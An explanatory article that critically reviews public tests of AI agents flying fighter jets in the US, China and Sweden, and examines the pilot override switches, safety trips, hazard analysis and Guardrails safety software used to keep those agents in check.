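Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials refused to give the ratio of wins to losses, citing "national security". Valpiani said only that the agents had "performed well in general". Hefron said that asking who won did not necessarily capture the nuance of the testing.

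Hefron has a point, because a simple count would be hard to interpret. The agent began some fights at an advantage and others at a disadvantage, and the software kept changing between flights. But DARPA could have published the results separately for each kind of start. Without those results, the public has no evidence on whether an agent can beat a human pilot in real jets.

In the Associated Press report *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) wrote that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no figures. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements, but did not say against whom. Before a live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights where it started on the attack, and to die in fewer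 than 10 per cent of those where it started on the defensive. These targets were for deciding whether an agent was ready to fly, so they do not measure how it then did against the F-16.

Kohler wrote for the Air Force that the test pilots did not have to use the safety switch at any point during the dogfights, which may have taken up only some of the 21 flights. The claim does not rule out disconnections by the aircraft's automatic monitor, which can also disconnect an agent.

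Suppose, generously, that nobody took over on any of the 21 flights. If the chance of a takeover on each flight was p, and the flights were independent, the chance of seeing none was

(1 − p)²¹

This falls to 5 per cent, the same cut-off as for Falco's five wins, when p is about 0.13. Even a record of no takeovers therefore could not rule out a takeover rate of up to about 13 per cent. If only five of the flights included dogfights, the figure would be 45 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would require about 300 consecutive flights without a takeover.

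The calculation also assumes that the same agent flew every time, but engineers were rewriting the software almost daily. The takeover record is better evidence about the test team than about any one agent. It shows that a careful team with a safety pilot, strict limits and a gradual build-up could get through these fights without an accident. Valpiani made a similar claim, saying the team had shown that such tests could be done "safely and responsibly".

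### The secretary's flight

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He had announced the flight to a Senate committee a few weeks earlier, saying he hoped that neither he nor the pilot with him would be needed. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that neither man touched the controls during the flight.

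The flight lasted about an hour and subjected Kendall to up to five times the force of gravity. Copp, who was at Edwards for the flight, reported that a second F-16 with a human pilot came within 1,000 feet of Kendall's jet, and Shield AI also mentions a crewed F-16. The Air Force called the opponent a "simulated threat", probably meaning that a friendly jet was playing the enemy, not that the opponent existed only in software.

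Kendall told the Associated Press afterwards that he had seen enough to trust this still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. Both statements can be true only if oversight can mean less than approving each shot, such as setting limits in advance or being on the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Copp also quotes, objects to handing "life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" at all.

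The flight was weak evidence for trusting the AI with weapons. It showed that the agent could manoeuvre close to another jet while people on board watched it. Deciding whether to fire also requires working out whether an aircraft is an enemy and whether there are people nearby who should not be hit, and in this flight everybody already knew what the other F-16 was. Kendall had other reasons for wanting the technology. He said it was "a security risk not to have it", and he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes.

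### Missiles and infrared

The next tests gave the agents tasks other than dogfighting. In late 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested an agent that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin announced the project, called HAVE REMY, in February 2026. According to Defense One (2026), the X-62A received a warning of a missile fired from the ground, and the agent flew an evasive manoeuvre without any action by the pilot.

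The warning and the missile were both simulated. Lockheed Martin trained the agent within hours on billions of simulated missions. The company's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points in the air and says they demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the jet flew much as it had in the simulator. Whether the manoeuvre would defeat a real missile depends on how well the simulated one matches it. The Aviationist points out that evasion normally involves decoy flares, chaff (strips that confuse radar) and jamming as well as hard turns.

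HAVE REMY extended the agents to a new task, but the agent still received most of the information a simulator would provide, because it did not have to detect a real missile. The students also helped develop monitoring software that compares an agent's behavior in the air with its behavior in simulation. If the software works, it could warn a test team that an agent has left the conditions it trained for, before the aircraft reaches any safety limit.

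In April 2026, the agents worked without perfect information about the opponent, at least for intercepts. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, a sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a crewed T-38, a small training jet, and passed its measurements to an agent that steered the X-62A into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports the company's statement that earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target.

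An infrared sensor gives the agent much less information than the simulator did. It measures the direction of a heat source well but, unlike radar, does not directly measure its distance. The agent has to estimate the distance another way, such as from how the direction changes as the X-62A moves, and steer by an estimate that may be wrong. Cloud can also block the sensor's view.

An intercept is easier than a dogfight, though. The attacker has to reach a suitable position behind or beside the target, and may have minutes to correct its course. In a dogfight, the opponent turns hard and can leave the sensor's field of view within seconds. The success rate also can't be calculated from the 27 intercepts without the number of attempts. The intercepts show that an agent can fly a real jet towards a real aircraft using a real sensor, but not yet that it can win a dogfight that way.

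A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran alongside the intercepts. Engineers tested the software for user-set boundaries, installed an agent from an outside supplier, and added chips for processing sensor data. The Air Force Test Center plans to fit the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar next, which would give an agent the distance to a target as well as its direction. As of early October 2026, the April flights appear to be the latest X-62A tests with published results.

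### Beyond visual range

In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights flown by AI as routine. DARPA's follow-up programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is about combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents had already fought beyond visual range in December 2022, but only one-on-one against a simulated adversary.

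Long-range fights remove more of the simulator's advantages. A radar may lose an aircraft, mistake a decoy for one, or show nothing because the enemy is jamming it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists "partial observability, concept drift and uncertainty" among the conditions AIR is meant to deal with. Partial observability means the agent sees only part of the situation. Concept drift means patterns it learned in training stop holding, for example when an enemy changes its tactics or missiles.

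Feedback also comes later. A pilot who turns the wrong way in a dogfight usually finds out within seconds, but a missile fired from dozens of miles away may take a minute to arrive. By then each side has made many more decisions, and it is hard to tell which ones determined the result. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which has to credit or blame individual actions. With several aircraft on each side, the training also has to separate one agent's contribution from its partners'.

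DARPA will test AIR's agents on ordinary F-16s converted under a programme called VENOM. The pilot flips a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back. An agent was flying one of these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida by the summer of 2026. They are closer than the X-62A to what the Air Force already flies, because the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. There are several of them, so DARPA can also test agents as a group.

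Those first flights tested whether the converted jets worked. DARPA (2026) announced no results from combat between groups of aircraft. Valpiani, who by then managed the programme at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of a modern war.

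## Trials in China and Sweden

Developers in China and Sweden have also tested AI agents against human pilots. The Chinese reports describe dogfights, first in a simulator and then between two small drones. In Sweden, an agent flew a full-size fighter against a crewed one in combat beyond visual range. DARPA's AIR programme is also working towards this kind of combat.

### A simulated opponent that learned from pilots

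In June 2021, about ten months after Falco's five wins in DARPA's simulator, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily reported that an AI opponent was beating air force pilots in training. According to Janes's summary of the report, Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot who had won an air combat assessment exercise, could beat the AI at first, but found it harder and harder and in the end could not beat it at all. According to DefenseMirror's *Chinese Air Force Pilots Pit their Skills against AI Opponents*, he once won narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, and the AI used the same tactic to defeat him in the next session.

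In the Chinese simulator, unlike in DARPA's contest, both the AI and the human could adapt between fights. But an agent that learns by trial and error normally needs thousands of fights, not one, to pick up a new tactic. Engineers might have added Fang's flight to the AI's training and let it practise many times before he came back. Or the AI may have already learned the tactic, and Fang may have recognised it only because he had just used it.

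Fang's brigade valued the AI as a sparring partner. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* quotes the brigade's commander, Du Jianfeng, praising the AI's "errorless tactical decisions". The air force had reportedly used it in training for years. A sparring partner only has to be hard to beat, so it doesn't need to work with real sensors, and its developers can give it the opponent's exact position.

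OODA Loop (2021) noted that China gave no specifics about the simulator, so outsiders cannot tell what the pilots saw on their displays, how realistically the simulated jets flew, or what the AI knew about its opponent. Like Banger, the pilots would not have felt the force of hard turns. There is also no count of wins and losses. Schneier (2021), in *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets*, quotes Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that foreign observers distrusted the state media but found the capabilities believable. This was reasonable, because Heron, a small company, had already done something similar. For the same reason, the Chinese account adds little to what the 2020 contest had shown.

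### Ninety seconds between two drones

In February 2023, Chinese military researchers reported a dogfight between real aircraft. Huang Juntao of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre led the project, which his team described in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* reports that an AI flew one small fixed-wing drone and a person on the ground flew the other. ForkLog's *AI pilot beats human in aerial dogfight in 90 seconds* adds that the AI ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer module, and that the human was an experienced remote pilot.

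The human moved first but soon had the AI in pursuit. According to South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the human then dived, hoping that the AI would follow and hit the ground. The AI instead took up an attacking position and waited for the human to pull up. The human then tried a rolling scissors, in which two aircraft roll around each other and each tries to force the other out in front, but this also failed. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds, the figure used in headlines, because the human could not get away, not because the AI had scored a kill.

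Unlike Falco, which won with head-on gunshots, the drone's AI won by staying in pursuit through two attempts to shake it off. It also did this in a real aircraft.

The human, however, had a poor view. A person flying a drone from the ground has to judge the fight from below or through a camera, and cannot feel the aircraft turn. Small aircraft also turn much faster than jets. The rate of a level turn, in radians per second, is

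g√(n² − 1) / v

where g is gravity, n the load and v the speed, as in the formula for turn radius. Suppose the drones flew at 25 metres per second and turned at three times the force of gravity. They would turn through 64 degrees every second, against about 15 for an F-16 at 600 miles per hour and seven times the force of gravity. If the pilot reacts half a second late, the opponent has already turned 32 degrees in the drone fight, but only about 7 in the jet fight. A computer on board hardly suffers from this delay. If the human's drone was also sending its position to the AI by radio, the AI had by far the better picture of the fight.

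All the evidence comes from the team that built the AI. The journal's reviewers could check the team's methods and reasoning, but not the flight. One fight against one remote pilot is weak evidence of how often the AI would win, especially if the team flew other fights and chose which to describe. The researchers nevertheless predicted an era of air combat in which AI would be "the king".

The same centre had earlier tested a learning method in a simulated fight between a drone and a jet. The South China Morning Post reported a claim that the method learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. Faster learning saves computing time but does not make the finished agent a better fighter.

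In May 2024, more than a year after the drone paper, an article in Fortune (2024) said there was "no indication" that China had found a way to test AI pilots outside a simulator. That was wrong if small drones count, but it may have been right about full-size fighters, the article's main subject.

### Why long range is a different problem

Falco won its gun fights by aiming better than Banger, but beyond visual range the missile steers itself to the target, and the pilot has to decide where to fly, when to fire and when to retreat. Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen fighter, likens this to playing chess at supersonic speed, though pilots, unlike chess players, have only partial information about their opponent's position.

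A fighter's radar points forward, so a pilot who turns away from an enemy aircraft usually loses radar contact with it. Even a good radar track does not show how many missiles the enemy has left or whether it has just fired one. Lockheed Martin's 2020 agent could choose its control inputs from the latest data alone, because that data included nearly everything it needed. An agent for long-range combat has to store earlier observations and estimate what has happened since.

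A missile's range also varies. Its motor typically burns for only part of the flight, and then the missile coasts and slows down. It loses speed much more slowly at 12,000 metres, where the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level. It also starts with the speed and height of the aircraft that fires it. Pilots who want to shoot from further away therefore climb and accelerate first, which uses fuel and can make them easier to detect.

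The target's own movement matters just as much. If a missile averages a speed of m and stays dangerous for t seconds, it can reach a target flying at speed v from a distance of

(m + v)t

if the target flies straight towards it, and (m − v)t if the target turns and runs at once. Take a missile that averages 1,000 metres per second for 60 seconds, and a target flying at 300. The first distance is 78 kilometres and the second is 42. Between the two, the shot works only if the target keeps coming for long enough. A pilot who fires at 70 kilometres will probably miss an alert enemy, but may force him to turn away. A pilot who waits until 42 has a much better shot, if he has not had to run from the enemy's missile by then.

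Many missiles need updates from the launching aircraft until their own seekers can find the target, so after firing, the pilot has to keep his radar on the enemy. This means flying roughly towards the enemy, who may be shooting back. A good decision also depends on what the enemy has guessed, so bluffing can help. A pilot who behaves as though he has fired may make the enemy turn away while keeping his own missile.

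These choices play out over minutes, and late feedback is harder to learn from, partly because reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for less than an immediate one. The training program multiplies the reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every decision between the action and the reward, so after k decisions it is worth

γᵏ

of its original value. A common choice for γ is 0.99. At ten decisions a second, a gun hit two seconds after a good turn still counts for 82 per cent of its value. A missile hit a minute later comes 600 decisions afterwards and counts for about 0.2 per cent, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it about the decision to fire. Developers can move γ closer to 1 or let the agent decide less often. With one decision every two seconds, the same missile hit counts for 74 per cent. That would be far too slow for a gun fight, but it may be enough at long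 range if ordinary flight-control software holds the chosen course in between.

An agent can therefore be excellent at dogfights and poor at long range, or the reverse.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

In 2025, Saab tested Centaur, a long-range air combat agent from the German defence technology company Helsing. Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter three times over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) dates the flights to 28 May and 3 June, while *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) dates all three to 28 May.

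On the third flight, Centaur faced what Saab called "a real Gripen D aircraft", quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. The word "real" suggests that the opponents on the first two flights were simulated. That may be why Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says those two took place "via a simulator", although Saab and Helsing counted them as Gripen flights.

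Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres. Felstead lists its inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. Centaur also signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot, and the missiles were simulated. Shephard Media describes a pilot following Centaur's commands, but Helsing and Saab both say that the aircraft handed control to Centaur.

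The pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the person judging Centaur's advice to fire was also the safety pilot. On the X-62A, two people shared this work. Johan Segertoft, head of Saab's Gripen business, says that an agent like Centaur frees up "brain power" for the pilot to do other things. A pilot who uses it that way has less attention left for checking the agent.

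Centaur had less help from the test set-up than the X-62A's agents had in 2023. It tracked the Gripen D with the Gripen E's own sensors, ten months before the X-62A's infrared intercepts. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar aircraft also sent data to both sides. Saab varied the starting distance, speeds and angle of approach, and sometimes cut off the command data to test how Centaur performed without it. The reported variations did not include jamming or decoys, both of which an enemy would probably use.

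The human opponent also had a fairer fight than the Chinese drone pilot. The Gripen D's pilot sat in a real cockpit, felt the turns and had support from the same radar aircraft. But the Gripen E is newer and has a more modern radar, so even a clear win for Centaur could have been partly due to the aircraft.

The missiles were simulated, so software determined whether each shot would have hit. If this software used the same missile model as Centaur's training, the flights could not have exposed an error in that model. For example, if the model overstated the missiles' performance and an agent learned to fire from too far away as a result, the software would still have counted its shots as hits.

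Saab stresses that the aircraft was a standard Gripen E and flew in civil airspace. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), the Gripen keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software. Engineers can therefore change the agent without recertifying the flight software. The X-62A's team, by contrast, had changed flight-critical software too. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said that the real work started in April and the jet flew eight weeks later.

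The flights were the first publicly confirmed case of an AI flying a frontline jet in long-range combat scenarios, according to Army Recognition. Sprenger (2025) made a broader claim, that this was the first time an AI application was in charge of real manoeuvres and recommended missile shots. That claim is harder to defend because AI agents had already been manoeuvring the X-62A for more than two years.

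### What Saab and Helsing claim

Neither company announced how many engagements Centaur won or lost. Helsing's head of AI, Antoine Bordes, said Centaur has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, flew with Centaur. He said it was no longer "a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported fighter, and that pilots who still had a chance would soon lose it.

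Wandt's cockpit experience makes him a useful witness, but he works for a company that wants to sell the aircraft. Saab also owns 5 per cent of Helsing, and Segertoft said Saab could already deliver the combination to a customer for further evaluation. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project and has an interest in a sober assessment, since the country plans to decide on its next fighter by 2031.

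Army Recognition reports that Wandt saw Centaur feint missile shots and then re-engage, as human pilots do. An agent could plausibly learn to bluff by playing against itself, because a copy that ignores every threat will eventually fly into a real missile. The same feints might not work on humans, who may not respond to the same signs as Centaur's copies, and one flight against a crewed Gripen is too little evidence to tell.

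He also said that Centaur stayed within the aircraft's limits and caused no disconnects. ZME Science reports that the safety pilot did not need to intervene. By the calculation used for the X-62A, three flights without a takeover are consistent with a takeover rate as high as 63 per cent per flight.

The companies' training figures are less impressive than they sound, because they mainly measure how much computing the developers used. Bordes estimated that Centaur had gained about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. Army Recognition gives a total of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, which is about 57 years of continuous flying, so Bordes may also have been counting years of continuous flight. A pilot who flies 200 hours a year would need more than 2,500 years to match that total. A Helsing director told ZME Science of a million hours gained in 72 hours. More practice helps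 only as far as the simulator resembles real combat.

### Saab's own agents

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents, rather than new versions of Centaur, on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes a family of agents from Saab's in-house "AI Fighter Pilot Academy", a set of tools for building, training and testing them. In the trials, an agent again controlled the jet in scenarios beyond visual range.

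NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, citing the trade publication FlightGlobal, reports that Saab had been developing the agents for two years, so the work had begun before Centaur flew. The trials also included practice at suppressing air defences, one of the missions that Nilsson had wanted in 2025 to try next. He says Saab tests its agents in simulation under difficult conditions, including jamming, before putting them in an aircraft. He has not ruled out more work with Helsing, whose agent flew under an 18-month state contract.

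Having its own agents lets Saab control how they are trained and changed, and use them in the uncrewed aircraft it is designing to accompany fighters. Saab has also made bigger claims about training than before. According to UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*, Nilsson said applying the system to a one-hour simulated flight could yield the equivalent of a billion hours of human flying (about 114,000 years of continuous flight).

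The announcement offered less evidence than the 2025 one. Таралеж's *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция* notes that Saab did not publish the exact dates, a detailed count of the flights or the results of individual tests. Saab has shown that a Gripen can carry long-range agents from two developers, but nobody outside the programme can say which is better or whether either can reliably beat a human pilot.

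Saab nevertheless expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Таралеж reports that Nilsson gave a wider estimate, from a few months to several years, because the Swedish armed forces and FMV will make the decision.

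## Override with a pilot on board

Every full-size fighter that an AI agent has flown in a public test has carried a pilot who could take back control. The reliability of this override depends largely on which components it shares with the agent. If the pilot's switch relies on the agent's computer, a single fault can disable both. The X-62A is the best-documented case because engineers have published a hazard analysis of a test proposed for it and the results of flights with an automatic safety system.

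### Switch, safety trips and training rules

On the X-62A, an agent's commands go through a test system that runs alongside the F-16's original flight-control computer. According to Calspan (2022), a company that supports the jet's test flights, this setup lets the original computer follow the safety pilot's commands as soon as the pilot uses the disengage switch. The aircraft can also disconnect the test system automatically if it detects an unsafe command.

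Kohler calls the safety pilots' ability to disengage the AI "independent", and mentions the lack of independent control as one reason for the earlier ban on machine learning in such systems. The switch works without any input from the agent, so the pilots can take control even if the agent freezes or sends bad commands.

Engineers call the X-62A's automatic limits "safety trips". According to The Air Current, the system dates from the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade that let AI agents fly the jet did not change it. Its monitor checks more than 200 limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what such a monitor can check: airspeed, roll rate, g-force, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and how far and fast the control surfaces move. The limits are tighter than an F-16 can withstand,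 so the safety pilot has room to recover.

The pilot needs this room because disconnecting an agent does not stop the motion it has started. A jet rolling at 180 degrees per second that takes half a second to stop will roll another 45 degrees. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the dogfighting programme. He told The Air Current that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly get better.

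The trips and the pilot stay the same when the agent changes. The team can therefore fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Gray said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

But normal F-16 flying includes practice dogfights, which are dangerous. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel Valpiani, the school's commandant, cites dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. The safety trips may do little to prevent such collisions, because the monitor described by Hobbs and colleagues checks only the jet's own condition, not where other aircraft are. The War Zone, however, reports that the trips also help avoid collisions and restrict the use of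 weapons. It may have used the term for all of the jet's protections, or the team may have added some trips for the dogfights.

Engineers also gave the agents the rules that human pilots follow in practice combat, such as minimum separation and a hard deck. A Pentagon list quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) also includes "clear avenues of fire", presumably meaning that nobody else is in the line of fire. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents' early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the live flights.

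A learned rule is a weaker protection than a switch or a safety trip. Penalising an agent during training for crossing a limit makes it less likely to do so, but it may still cross the limit in an unfamiliar situation. Only something outside the agent can then correct it.

The agents rarely, if ever, seem to have needed this correction. The test pilots did not use the safety switch in the dogfights, and Lieutenant Colonel Hefron, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control from the AI on the preceding flights either. Those flights therefore provide no example of a pilot using the switch to rescue the jet. Routine handovers are probably common, but a handover in steady flight is much easier than one when a collision is imminent. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an engineer switches the agent off after every exercise and the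 safety pilot resumes control.

### The VENOM switch

In July 2026, an AI agent flew one of the F-16s that DARPA and the Air Force had converted under the VENOM programme. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the jets had begun airworthiness flights the month before. The conversion, called the VENOM Autonomy Kit, connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, and a test pilot in the cockpit switches between human and AI control.

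Smith calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop, while DARPA calls it human-on-the-loop. DARPA's term describes the flying more accurately, because the agent does not wait for approval of each manoeuvre.

DARPA does not say in its announcement whether the switch is independent of the software it cuts off. It does say that the kit left the F-16's core software unchanged, which suggests that the jet can fly normally once the kit is no longer controlling it. The switch might break the connection between the kit and the flight controls, which would work even if the kit's computer had frozen. Or it might send a message telling the kit's software to stop sending commands, in which case the pilot would notice no difference until the software failed.

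The announcement also doesn't mention an automatic monitor like the X-62A's safety trips. An ordinary F-16's flight-control software limits how hard the jet can turn, and it should limit an agent's turns too if the agent's commands pass through it. But these limits don't give the pilot control when an agent behaves badly, so the VENOM pilot may have to notice the problem without help.

### Looking for unsafe commands

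Hobbs and colleagues used a proposed test called Have Leash to look for ways such an arrangement could fail. A neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A run-time assurance system would correct any commands from the network that risked causing a collision or taking the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. An envelope monitor, such as the X-62A's safety trips, would check the aircraft's own limits, and a safety pilot would watch over everything.

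The method, called systems-theoretic process analysis, treats accidents as control failures rather than only as component failures. An aircraft can crash even when every component works as designed, for example because two components use different units. If the assurance system sends a speed of 600 feet per second (about 355 knots) to a component that expects knots, the aircraft will try to fly at 600 knots.

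The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or the destruction of the aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another jet. They then draw a diagram of every signal between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal, they consider what would happen if it were missing, came when it should not, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. They call any of these errors that could lead to a hazard an unsafe control action. They then work out what could cause each unsafe control action and write a requirement to prevent it.

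The method reveals a weakness in the takeover itself. The pilot's stick commands go continuously to a selector, which determines whether the pilot or the agent controls the aircraft. But the pilot's request to take over goes first to the envelope monitor, which tells the selector to give the pilot control. The takeover switch is therefore independent of the agent but not of the monitor, and if the monitor has failed, flipping the switch may do nothing. Hobbs and colleagues want the monitor to default to pilot control whenever it has a fault.

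| Signal | What can go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's request to take over | A faulty monitor does not pass it on | Warn the pilot of the fault and default to pilot control |
| Pilot's stick commands | A fault stops them from reaching the selector | Two to four separate signal paths |
| Display of who has control | The pilot doesn't know that the monitor has disconnected the agent, so nobody is flying | Correct the error or follow a contingency plan |
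| Corrected commands from the assurance system | The calculation takes too long and the correction comes late | Leave spare time in each computing cycle |
| Lead aircraft's position report | The report is wrong or missing, and the wingman gets too close | Check the report on both aircraft and follow a contingency plan |

The analysis also counts a failed test as a loss, so disconnecting the agent unnecessarily is another unsafe control action by the monitor. This could happen when the aircraft is flying near a limit and sensor noise makes it appear to have crossed that limit.

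The results are a list of requirements for a hypothetical flight, and the team describes them as work in progress. They do not show that the X-62A has any of these faults or that it meets all of the requirements. The method gives no probabilities, and it can miss failures that the analysts do not think of. It is useful because it directs analysts to the connections around the agent, which a test of the agent's flying would not examine.

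### Guardrails

A safety trip takes the agent off the controls and ends the exercise. This is acceptable in an occasional emergency, but it makes flying near a limit impractical, because slightly exceeding the limit hands the jet to the pilot. An alternative is to correct the agent's commands just enough to keep the aircraft safe, then return control to the agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Guardrails, and its flights on the X-62A.

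Guardrails starts with a backup manoeuvre that engineers choose in advance. A simple example is a pull-up to avoid a floor. A jet descending at speed v that accelerates upwards at a loses a height of

v² / (2a)

before it stops descending. Suppose that it is descending at 300 feet per second and can manage a net upward acceleration of 3 g, or about 97 feet per second squared. It needs about 3 seconds and loses about 470 feet. To stay above a floor at 1,000 feet, it therefore has to start pulling up by about 1,470 feet. The pilot would feel about 4 g, because 1 g only offsets gravity.

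This example shows why checking the current altitude is not enough. At 1,200 feet the jet is still above the floor, but it will go through it whatever anyone does. If it were flying level at 1,200 feet, it would be safe. Guardrails therefore keeps predicting the trajectory that the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. The aircraft is in the "safe set" if this trajectory breaks no limit and ends with the manoeuvre complete, in a condition that the backup controller can maintain. The margin, m, is the smaller of two quantities:

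m = min(smallest margin along the predicted path, margin at its end)

In the pull-up example, m is simply the height of the predicted lowest point above the floor.

Guardrails predicts the result of one manoeuvre, which is much faster than calculating every condition from which some manoeuvre would save the aircraft. The full calculation is possible in principle but becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and the model in Guardrails has eight, including altitude, heading and roll rate. Predicting one manoeuvre is more cautious, because Guardrails treats the aircraft as unsafe whenever its chosen manoeuvre would fail, even if a different one would work.

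Guardrails then blends two commands, one from the pilot or agent and one from the backup controller:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot or agent + λ × backup

The blend, λ, runs from 0, where the pilot or agent has full control, to 1, where the backup does. Singletary's team used

λ = e^(−βm)

for margins of zero or more. The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup takes over.

Suppose β is set so that λ is one half at a margin of 100 feet, and the pilot commands 1 g while the backup commands 4 g. At 2,000 feet, still descending at 300 feet per second, the jet has a margin of about 530 feet. λ is about 0.03 and the combined command is 1.1 g, so the pilot would barely notice the difference. At the same rate of descent, the command would be 2.5 g at 1,570 feet and the full 4 g at 1,470 feet. In practice, the early part of the pull would have slowed the descent and increased the margin,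 so the jet would level off gradually and λ might never reach 1.

This method belongs to the theory of control barrier functions, which are positive or zero while the system is safe. The controller keeps the function from becoming negative. Singletary and colleagues rely on a proof that the blend keeps the aircraft in the safe set whatever the pilot does, as long as the aircraft behaves like the model.

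The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A was a level turn of 180 degrees, not a pull-up. A level turn takes the jet away from a geofence, a boundary that it must not cross, without taking it through a floor or ceiling. Guardrails turned in whichever direction was shorter. The turn-radius formula used earlier for dogfights can also be written as

v² / (g tan φ)

where φ is the bank angle. At 450 knots and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 10,400 feet, so a jet flying straight at the geofence would have to start turning nearly two miles away. Banking at 75 degrees cuts this to about 4,800 feet but requires 3.9 g.

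### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team flew Guardrails on five flights in September 2024, covering 14 test scenarios. Human pilots deliberately gave it unsafe commands. In one test, Guardrails enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through both, but the jet stayed between them. The pilot never completely lost control, because λ stayed below 1.

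In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. The hardest tests combined a geofence, a floor and g-limits. In one, the pilot turned away, regained control, then turned back with the nose down for a second attempt. Guardrails let the pilot pull up from the floor but limited the command to 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits.

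The altitude and geofence limits held in all the results the team describes. The g-limits did not hold exactly, although the team reports a 100 per cent success rate. Guardrails kept the command between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the jet approached a commanded force smoothly and never overshot it, but the real jet did overshoot. Tighter limits on the command would have left room for this.

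A deviation of a fraction of a g is harmless, but other model errors might not be. Guardrails did not model changes in airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. A wing's maximum lift falls with the square of speed, so a jet that can pull at most 4 g at 400 knots can pull only about 2 g at 280. In the pull-up example, that loss of speed would cut the net upward acceleration from 3 g to 1 g and increase the height lost to about 1,400 feet. If the software still calculated with 3 g and started the pull-up at 1,470 feet, the jet would bottom out about 70 feet above the ground instead of 1,000.

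The X-62A tests did not carry this risk, because the floor was about three miles above the desert and the pilot could take over. The pilot did so at the end of one test, and the change is visible in the published data. The proof is a reason to expect good results beyond the 14 scenarios, but only where the model is accurate. Without it, the scenarios would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for takeovers. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software, so an independent test would be useful.

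No AI agent flew the jet in these scenarios. The mathematics allows for one, because it makes almost no assumptions about where the commands come from. A pilot trying to break the limits may also be a harder test than an agent trying to complete a task. But an agent can change its commands faster than a human can move a stick, which could expose delays and vibrations in the aircraft that the simplified model leaves out.

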